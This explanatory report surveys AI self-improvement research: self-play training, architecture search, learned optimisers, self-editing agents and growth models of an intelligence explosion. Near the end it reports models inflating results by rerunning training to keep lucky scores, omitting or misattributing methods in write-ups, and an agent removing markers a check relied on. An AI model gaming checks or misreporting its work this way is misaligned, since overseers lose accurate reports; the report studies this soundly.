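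*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, with a new system that adds a Judge, which trains along with its other two models. *π-Play* (2026) uses self-play to improve models at searching for information, and *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that work with images. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats a form of self-play as imitation, which has an upper limit. All these experiments used fairly small models, such as ones with 4 or 8 billion weights.

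| Experiment | Subject | Improvement | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, in Chu and colleagues | Mathematics, reasoning and following instructions | 44.9 to 49.6 in two rounds | After round 2 |
| G-Zero, in Chu and colleagues | The same | 44.9 to 47.4 in two rounds | After round 2 |
| J-Zero, in Chu and colleagues | The same | 44.9 to 54.4 in ten rounds | Not by round 10 |
| *π-Play* | Search and reasoning | Large in round 1, then modest | After round 2 |
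| *MM-Zero* | Visual mathematics | 50.7 to 54.1 in three rounds | Not by round 5 |
| *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* | Four general tests | Substantial in the first few rounds | After round 3 |

R-Zero gained 2.4 points a round before it peaked, while J-Zero averaged just under one point. These rounds are short. J-Zero, for example, trains its Solver for only 15 steps in each round. A laboratory could run many such rounds between two public releases.

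*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of checking the problems a model is trained on. In the study, a model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict what they would print. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. With this filter, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent, even when the model's rewards for its predictions depended on the programs' real output.

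With the filter in place, accuracy reached 67 per cent even when the Solver earned rewards only for agreeing with itself. Those rewards carried no information about the right answers, so the Solver was probably using abilities from its original training. That would help explain why the first rounds often bring the largest gains.

Final accuracy could fall abruptly as the filter let through more faulty programs. It was still 65 per cent when 20 per cent of them got through, but only 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent did. The Solver's agreement with itself had already begun to diverge from its real accuracy when only 5 per cent got through, but a developer who looked only at the test score would have noticed almost nothing.

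Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving after about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused stored problems. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the new problems qualified for the training data. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. *R-Few*, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), does something similar by showing the Challenger a few human examples and mixing human problems with synthetic ones.

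*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to keep generating useful problems for much longer. A model called the Solver, with 7 billion weights, tried to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. For each statement still unproved, a second model wrote a related but easier one. A third model, the Guide, scored the new statements for relevance and clarity.

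After 200 rounds, the Solver had proved more of the original statements than a model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts at each. The comparison was uneven, because the Solver, though smaller, had about 1,600 attempts per statement. Training still helped, since making many attempts without it produced fewer proofs. The Solver also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 statements that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had never proved.

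Without the Guide, the second model learned to write long, convoluted statements, more than 80 per cent of which joined several claims with "or". The Solver could prove many of them, but doing so taught it little that helped with the original statements. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the second model, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that model could write. They estimate that the full system would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the original statements, compared with 65.5 per cent without the Guide. But the curve they fitted always has a ceiling, so the fit alone does not show that progress must stop at those levels.

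A Judge that never improves can also limit the Solver. When Chu and colleagues froze J-Zero's Judge, the system kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. To train the Judge without human labels, they used pairs of answers where they could predict which was better. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer built from solutions to easier sub-problems should also be better than one written in a single attempt. A separate AI model agreed with this second prediction 21 per cent of the time in the first round, but 70 to 80 per cent in later rounds, once the Solver could solve the sub-problems.

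The Judge is part of what Liu and colleagues call the Improver, so J-Zero is a limited example of an Improver getting better, although, unlike some other systems, it does not rewrite its improvement procedure. The Judge started as an existing model for scoring answers, so the method's "zero data" label excludes the data used to train that model.

J-Zero improved most on open-ended tasks, such as writing and personal advice, where no program can determine the right answer. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of such tasks, rose from 6 to 29. Because AlpacaEval uses automatic graders, part of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that AI judges favor. If developers find a dependable judge for a subject such as law, models might improve at it very quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go, until the judge can no longer tell their better answers from their worse ones.

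## What compute spent on architecture search and meta-optimisation buys

Self-play and self-written problems improve what a model can do but mostly leave its learning method unchanged. A better method could matter more, because every later model can use it. Finding one takes a lot of compute, since a search that tries N methods has to run the inner training loop N times. To cause a sudden jump, the search has to find a very good method within a limited number of trials.

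### Nine large trials or nine thousand small ones

Suppose a company plans a final training run of 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) and has nine times as much experimental compute, meaning computing power for trial runs. The size of the final run is realistic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations.

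Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 per cent of it went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

The estimate for OpenAI is rough because the research organisation Epoch AI based it on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and had to guess how many years the company spread its research costs over. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion.

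Nine times the spending also buys less than nine times the experiments, because part of the money pays for synthetic data and for models that the company never releases, and chips often stand idle between experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies the way laboratories divide their research spending as one of the biggest unknowns. The total is growing, though. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research computing at a projected $9 billion for 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run was smaller. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development.

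If the whole budget of 9 × 10^26 operations went to trials, the company could run nine at full size or 9,000 with a thousandth of the compute each. If it shrank the model and the training text equally, each smaller trial would use about one thirty-second as many weights and as much text.

How much the extra trials are worth depends on how good ideas are distributed. Suppose the ideas that researchers might try vary in quality along a bell curve, and the company keeps the best one it finds. The table gives the average quality of that idea, in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above an average idea:

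| Trials | Best idea |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 3.2 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 |
| 90,000 | 4.4 |

These figures assume that a trial measures an idea's value perfectly, but small trials don't, because some ideas help small models and do nothing for large ones. If the correlation between small-scale and full-scale results is 0.5, the expected benefit of the winning idea halves from 3.8 to 1.9, which is still better than the 1.5 from nine full-size trials. Below a correlation of about 0.4, the nine large trials have the higher expected benefit. A company can also combine the two, for example by running 1,000 small trials with the compute of one large trial and then testing the best eight ideas at full size.

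If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, search has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 9,000 trials to 90,000 costs ten times as much and improves the best idea by about 14 per cent. A company that kept buying more trials of this kind would see steady but rather disappointing progress.

The value of ideas may not follow a bell curve. The transformer, for example, was worth far more than a typical change to a network's design. If every tenfold increase in trials doubled the value of the best idea, the best idea from 9,000 trials would be eight times as valuable as the best from nine. Most searches would then find little, but occasionally one would find a very large improvement. The case for a jump from architecture search therefore depends on whether there are very good designs that people have missed and a search can find.

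### The price of rerunning evolution

Natural selection did find such a design. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation that took. Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds, the time since the first animals with neurons, by about 10^25 operations a second for all their nervous systems together, which gives 10^41 operations. Epoch AI lists this "evolution anchor" among six that Cotra used to guess the compute needed to train a transformative AI. Another is the "lifetime anchor", the computation that one human brain performs while it grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the brain performs 10^24 operations.

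In these terms, a run of 10^26 operations equals a hundred human lifetimes of inner-loop learning, but only one part in 10^15 of evolution's outer loop. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, they would take more than 21 years to reach the outer loop's 10^41 operations.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which a rerun of evolution would require. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes lowering the upper bound to 1.79 × 10^40, but at fivefold growth this would bring the date forward by only about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check which found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Faster growth would also bring the date forward, but nobody will be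 able to afford an outer loop on evolution's scale soon.

Cotra treated 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound because engineers should need far less. An engineered search can propose better changes than random mutation, use smaller trials, or learn more from each trial. Researchers have spent a decade working on all three.

### Architecture search from 2016 to 2021

The modern work began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google. Their search worked as follows:

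1. A network called the controller writes the description of a new network, one layer at a time.
2. A program trains that network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
3. The trained network's accuracy on photographs it has not seen becomes the controller's reward, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat choices that worked.

The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips at a time. The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points better than the best earlier network of similar design. The improvement was larger on a text-prediction task, where perplexity was 3.6 points lower than the previous record.

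The compute needed for a search then fell quickly. In 2017, Zoph, Le and two colleagues had the controller design only a small block of layers, which they stacked many times to make a full network. This took about 2,000 chip-days, compared with some 22,400 for the original search. The block, found on CIFAR-10, also worked well in a much larger network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million bigger photographs. That network scored 82.7 per cent, 1.2 points above the best human design, and needed 28 per cent fewer operations.

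ENAS, a 2018 method from some of the same researchers, avoided training each candidate from scratch. It built one large network that contained every candidate, so candidates shared weights and a new one could be scored almost immediately. DARTS, from the same year, mixed all the possible operations at each point where a designer would have to choose one, and let ordinary training adjust the proportions. The outer loop could then learn from the direction in which the error fell, instead of waiting for a single score at the end of each run.

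| Search | Cost in chip-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | about 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Block search, 2017 | about 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | less than 1 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | about 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search with shared weights, 2019 | a few | 2.85% |

The last row comes from *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), by Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar. They picked architectures at random, scored them with shared weights as ENAS does, and got almost the same result as the sophisticated methods. This is partly because a random sample of 60 designs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the best 5 per cent (1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954). If the best 5 per cent are all about equally good, a more sophisticated search can do only slightly better.

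The rest of the explanation is that people had chosen what to search. They drew on years of experience with networks that worked to decide which operations a block could contain and how its parts could connect. Nearly every design in such a space is decent, and none is very different from what people already knew. Most of the improvement from 3.65 per cent to below 3 also came with better training tricks, which would have helped human designs too. So although the compute needed for a search did fall from 22,400 chip-days to less than one, the search itself never added much.

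The best result for language models came from *Primer* (2021), in which David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to modify the program that defines a transformer, in small steps and with few restrictions. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes, one of which was squaring the output of a common function inside the network. A Primer model with 1.9 billion weights matched an ordinary transformer on a set of language tasks using about a third of the training compute.

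A threefold saving is large for one search, but how sudden it is depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability) was already rising. If it was rising threefold a year, the search put its users one year ahead of the trend, whereas AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate discontinuity. Other designers could copy both changes in a few lines of code.

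### Rules for learning that machines found

An outer loop can also search for the learning rule itself. The usual rules for adjusting weights are short formulas that people wrote. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small network, which takes the errors and recent corrections as input and outputs how far to move each weight of the network being trained.

The largest attempt to train an optimiser was VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google published in 2022. They trained it on many kinds of small learning tasks, using about 4,000 chip-months of compute. VeLO then needed no tuning. On half of the 83 tasks in the team's own test, it was more than four times as fast as the standard human-written optimiser, Adam, running with a well-chosen learning rate.

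But Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO did badly on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, both beyond anything in its training. A group that re-examined it in 2023 found that it reduced training loss no faster than its competitors and had an important setting that did need tuning. The 4,000 chip-months had produced a rule that worked best on problems small and short enough to have been in the outer loop. Human-written rules can have the same weakness. In a 2025 comparison by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, the best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned standard rule on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

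Meta-optimisation has produced a better result in reinforcement learning. After an agent acts and sees what happened, a learning rule sets targets for what it should have predicted and how likely each action should have been. Researchers spent decades refining these rules by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a second network, the meta-network, to calculate the targets instead. Many agents learned different games using the same meta-network. The program then calculated how a slight change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the weights to increase those rewards.

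The resulting learning rule, DiscoRL, beat every established human-designed rule on 57 Atari games and on a separate set of games not used in its discovery. When the outer loop included 103 environments, the rule improved further on environments outside that set.

DiscoRL needed surprisingly little compute to find its best version, about 600 million steps of play per game, which is equivalent to three ordinary experiments on the same 57 games. A researcher testing rules by hand would get only three scores from that much play, while DiscoRL's outer loop learned many times over how to adjust every weight of the meta-network. This is probably the strongest evidence that better outer loops can search without a full training run for each candidate.

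DiscoRL is weaker evidence for a jump. It beat the best human-designed learning rules, but on games where agents trained with those rules already played far better than people. Its experiments used agents that were small compared with language models, and did not include language models. If the method did work for language models, its first success could raise capability abruptly, because a better rule would help with every task that reinforcement learning can train. VeLO's advantage did not carry over to large models, so a laboratory would still have to show that a rule discovered on small models keeps its advantage on large ones.

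### Language models as the source of ideas

Zoph and Le's controller started with no information about networks. Language models are trained on the research literature, so their first proposals are already better than random changes. In 2025, two systems used language models to propose changes.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It prompts a Gemini model to improve some of the best programs, runs the new versions and adds the good ones to the collection. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that frees 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it made one important component of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster.

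That last change, a 23 per cent speed-up of one component, shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The speed-up cuts the component's running time by about 19 per cent, so the component must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. On a run of 10^26 operations, a 1 per cent saving frees 10^24, enough for a great deal more searching. But halving the compute needed for training would take about 70 improvements of that size. Good engineers make contributions of this kind, and a company that collects many of them progresses quickly and smoothly.

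ASI-Arch, a system from researchers in China, searched for new model architectures. Language models proposed designs, wrote the code, ran the trials and analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 chip-hours and found 106 linear-attention designs that its creators judged better than earlier ones. Linear attention replaces the mechanism by which transformers use earlier parts of a text, and it needs less compute. The paper's title compares these discoveries with AlphaGo's most famous move.

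Each experiment took about 11 chip-hours on average, so the models were tiny, with about 20 million weights in the first stage and 340 million when the most promising designs were checked. The number of successful designs grew linearly with computing time, at about one per 190 chip-hours. The paper presents this as a scaling law for discovery. If this holds, doubling the compute produces twice as many successful designs, which is much better than the diminishing returns of a bell curve. But the law counts designs that pass a threshold and doesn't measure how good the best one is, and a hundred small variations on one idea may be worth little more than the first.

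Newer searches are easier to compare with human work. The AI company Prime Intellect set agents to improve the optimiser for a language model with 124 million weights, in a public contest to reach a fixed error in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a tuned baseline that takes 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but had to find it on their own. The best result anyone has claimed in the contest is 2,600 steps, a saving of only 21 per cent after a long public effort by many people. Even an excellent search cannot produce a jump on a problem that has had this much attention unless everyone has missed something.

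Anthropic estimates that research carried out by AI used about 12 per cent of the company's AI research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's original analysis, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that outsiders track such figures to see how fast development is moving. However, this figure measures what goes into the outer loop, and a company could double it without finding anything better.

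### Systems that edit their own improvement procedure

AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays the same even as its programs improve. Other systems let the procedure change too, as the argument for runaway progress requires. Liu and colleagues divide an agent into a model and a harness, the surrounding software that manages its instructions, memory and tools. Editing the harness is much cheaper than training a model, so most experiments have started with the harness.

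The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with good scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads a record of its failures and changes its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

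Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Versions of the system with a fixed editing procedure, or without the archive, did worse.

The language model inside the agent never changed, so much of the gain came from making better use of abilities it already had. At 50 per cent, the agent was only about as good as the best open designs by people. A gain of thirty points during the roughly two-week run would look like a jump to anyone who followed only this agent, but the best published score barely moved.

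Another limitation of the experiment is that the agent's task, programming, is also the skill it needs to edit its own code, so getting better at one automatically means getting better at the other. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, say, does not automatically get better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* (2026), from an overlapping group, addresses this by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that does the editing in a single program, all of which the system can rewrite. The system built itself a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked. In Liu and colleagues' terms, these additions made the Improver better, and they also sped up improvement in subjects other than the one where they arose.

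MetaRSI, the system in Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, extends the editing to the model's weights. It can turn the model's experience into checked training data, edit the harness, and train the model. A scheduler orders these three operations and adjusts how each proposes changes. After a full pass, called a term, a higher level can revise the scheduler's policy. The same model performs every role, so no stronger model supplies the answers. The system has no access to the final test.

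The order matters because each change has a drawback that another can remove. A new tool or instruction in the harness helps immediately but takes up space in the model's input every time the model runs. The system can add the tool, collect data on tasks it makes possible, train the model on that data and then delete the tool. If this works, the model keeps the ability.

Tan and colleagues call the revision of the scheduling policy the meta-update. Over successive terms, the gain per term fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the meta-update, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it. The meta-update was clearly worth having, since it made the gain about one and a half times as large at the start and twice as large at the end. But its absolute advantage shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7.

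For progress to accelerate, each term would have had to add more than the last or take much less time. To maintain the original pace, the last term with the meta-update would have had to take about a fifth as long as the first. Editing the improvement procedure raised the curve without changing its shape. If a laboratory ran all the terms between two releases, the public would see one larger step, but the laboratory could not expect another step of that size from running the loop again.

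Shrinking gains do not prove that the Improver got worse, because points near the top of a test are often harder to win. The loop also used the same model throughout. If a company replaced that model with a much better one every few months, each replacement could bring more large gains. Those gains would follow the pace of model releases, so they would be sudden only if the releases were sudden.

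All these systems need a way to tell whether a change helped. Of 45 recent self-improving systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69 per cent check themselves against something a machine can score automatically, such as a program's tests or an answer key. Their count of working improvement loops across subjects rose from 22 to 55 in August 2026, but all 33 new loops were in subjects where a test, an exact answer or a simulation can show whether a result is correct. Models were reasonably capable in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, but these subjects had almost no loops, apart from one narrow system that classifies criminal charges.

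AI research lies somewhere between these extremes. A training run produces a number that a machine can read, which is why architecture search was possible in 2016. It is harder to score the choice of which experiment to run, or the judgment of whether its result is meaningful.

### Whether current models can invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of the whole process. Owen and Bye asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

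Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours. On the type of chip that Denain and Wu assume, running at a quarter of its top speed, that is about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. This is more compute than most academic projects have, but about 1/37,000 of a training run of 10^26 operations.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, on a generous reading, achieved 35 per cent of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

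Both models also made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out.

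For an outer loop, this is worse than a wasted experiment because the next generation inherits whatever the loop selects. If it selects lucky runs, it passes on useless methods and then builds on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem in a side experiment meant to stop agents from making false claims about using tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check depended on. People can catch such failures by repeating the experiments, but Owen and Bye point out that having to check everything takes away much of the benefit of automated research.

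While Owen and Bye were preparing the results, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made the task much easier, since the models only had to implement an idea they had been trained on. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not disclose this, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results and credited its score to another change that had contributed little. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

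The newer results therefore measure how well models execute an idea, and they suggest that this is a bottleneck too. One task is too narrow to represent all of AI research, and AI labs' own agents have better tools, more compute and people to correct them. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. They plan to repeat the test with other innovations. If the score climbs from 15 per cent through 40 and 70 over several releases, automated invention will have arrived gradually, but if it stays low and then reaches 100 in one release, there will have been little sign of it in the models just before.

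## When gains compound from one generation to the next

If AI systems learn to invent good training methods, each improvement will help them find the next. The effect on progress depends on how much each improvement helps. A model that is 10 per cent better at research might make 10 per cent more progress, much more than that, or hardly any more because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this loop, partly to forecast how capable AI will become. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of leading AI systems, wants to know whether the rapid growth of the past five years will speed up (METR, 2026).

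### One equation, several kinds of growth

Many of these models come down to the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A measures some property of the AI systems, such as how efficiently they use compute. The left side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how the speed changes as A grows. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 0.5, doubling A makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and if r is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast.

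It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | Singular, at 3.4 years |
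| 2 | 17 hours | 2.0 years | Singular, at 2 years |

When r is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. Growth is singular when r is above 1, meaning that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. This happens because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. For example, if each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, r is about 1.32. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation breaks down after five years.

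In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way. The equation may still describe a long period of growth before some limit takes effect, just as an exponential curve describes a population's early growth before food runs short.

Whatever the value of r, A rises smoothly, even in the last hours before a singularity. The equation describes acceleration, and an observer will see a sudden jump only if they measure A too rarely.

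### The case for high returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares an AI that improves itself to an investor who reinvests the profits. To show how much depends on the rate of return, he describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction would die out if the factor was below 1 and grow if it was above 1. Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

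Yudkowsky describes three futures for AI. In a "fizzle", each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. In a "combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that already reinvests its gains. In an "explosion", an AI improves itself so quickly, and with such large gains, that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because an AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger or faster. People could not do this, so they developed farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains. He also thinks human minds leave a lot of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

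His argument from human evolution supports the same conclusion. He calls the step from natural selection to self-improvement "folding in" because the mind now supplies the pressure that used to come from outside.

How much this speeds up progress depends on the curve being folded. Suppose that a total effort P, added up over all of history, produces a capability A = P^m, and that the AI supplies new effort in proportion to A. A line of calculus then gives r = 2 − 1/m:

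- If capability rises in proportion to total effort (m = 1), r is 1 and growth is exponential.
- If it rises with the square of total effort (m = 2), r is 1.5 and growth is singular.
- If it rises only with the square root (m = 0.5), r is 0 and progress is a straight line.

Yudkowsky describes natural selection's curve as "linear or moderately superlinear". If it was linear, folding it in gives exponential growth, with doublings that never get shorter. His argument needs the superlinear reading for growth that keeps accelerating, and fossils are a poor guide to the difference. (An exponential with a doubling time of a week would be alarming enough, of course.)

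He also predicts that an AI improving itself without outside help will either get stuck or start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range of systems in between that improve slowly and steadily. Slow and steady gains from AI research today don't contradict this prediction, because AI laboratories give their systems a great deal of outside help.

### The case for diminishing returns

The opposing view starts from the number of possible designs that researchers have to search. If that number grows exponentially, each fixed gain might take ten times as much effort as the last. Capability would then grow with the logarithm of effort. An AI that had absorbed a million units of effort would have a capability of 6. If it put those 6 units into improving itself, it would reach 6.000003. Yudkowsky sets out this objection himself, since it is what a fizzle would require.

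In chess, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of Elo points, which seems to support the case for diminishing returns. But each of those equal gains multiplies the odds of winning, so the odds rise exponentially with the number of doublings. Better ideas have also brought large gains without more computing power. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 with a rating of about 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion.

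The broader record of research is more worrying for Yudkowsky's case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Yudkowsky concedes the pattern and suspects that many sciences now get roughly constant progress from exponentially growing investment. But he blames social factors that reduce how much each added researcher contributes. These factors might affect a community of AI copies less.

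The economist Charles Jones combined both kinds of diminishing returns in a model from 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of what it already has. For any β above 0, percentage growth falls unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

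Full automation would make L rise. If A is the efficiency of AI researchers, doubling A lets a fixed stock of chips run twice as many of them. Replacing L with a multiple of A turns the equation into the earlier one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. It can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

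### What the research record implies

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. A ratio above 1 means that progress would accelerate after full automation. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three fields the plausible range extends below 1.

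Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, about the current pace, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast within roughly 17 months. In the same equation, efficiency becomes infinite about two months later, so the equation must stop holding before then.

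The λ value of 1.40 is suspect. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. A likely reason for the high value is that compute grew rapidly in the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may attribute gains from compute to researchers. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99, and the acceleration would disappear.

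Other errors may bias the estimates in the opposite direction. They leave out most improvements made after a model's basic training. The estimates also treat a better AI as a larger number of equal researchers, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The measurements are also crude. For example, Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting paper authors.

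The 17-month calculation also leaves out a speedup that might come on the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI uses perhaps 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. If full automation arrived overnight, research would abruptly speed up before any gains had compounded, though this still wouldn't be a jump in capability. In practice, companies are automating research task by task, and the AI researchers would have to share the existing compute for experiments.

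### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies when AI does only part of the research. They measure each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Four of these are needed:

- *a*, the response of the speed of discovery to research effort
- *b*, its response to the efficiency already achieved
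- *c*, the response of research effort to AI capability
- *d*, the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the speed of discovery changes by *b* per cent directly, and by *a* × *c* × *d* per cent because AI researchers have become more capable. Percentage growth increases only if the speed rises by more than the 1 per cent that efficiency did. So the condition is *b* + *acd* > 1, or, rearranged:

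[a / (1 − b)] × c × d > 1

The left side is the loop strength. Its first factor is the return to research, which in Jones's terms is λ/β, the ratio that Ho and Whitfill estimated. Full automation with a fixed stock of chips would make *c* × *d* equal to 1, so only this ratio would matter.

The return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency, *g*, divided by the growth rate of research effort, *h*. While *g* is constant, the speed of discovery must also grow at rate *g*, so *ah* + *bg* = *g*, and therefore *a*/(1 − *b*) = *g*/*h*. Each year, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level, while research staff and chips have each roughly tripled. The two rates are about equal, so the return is about 1.

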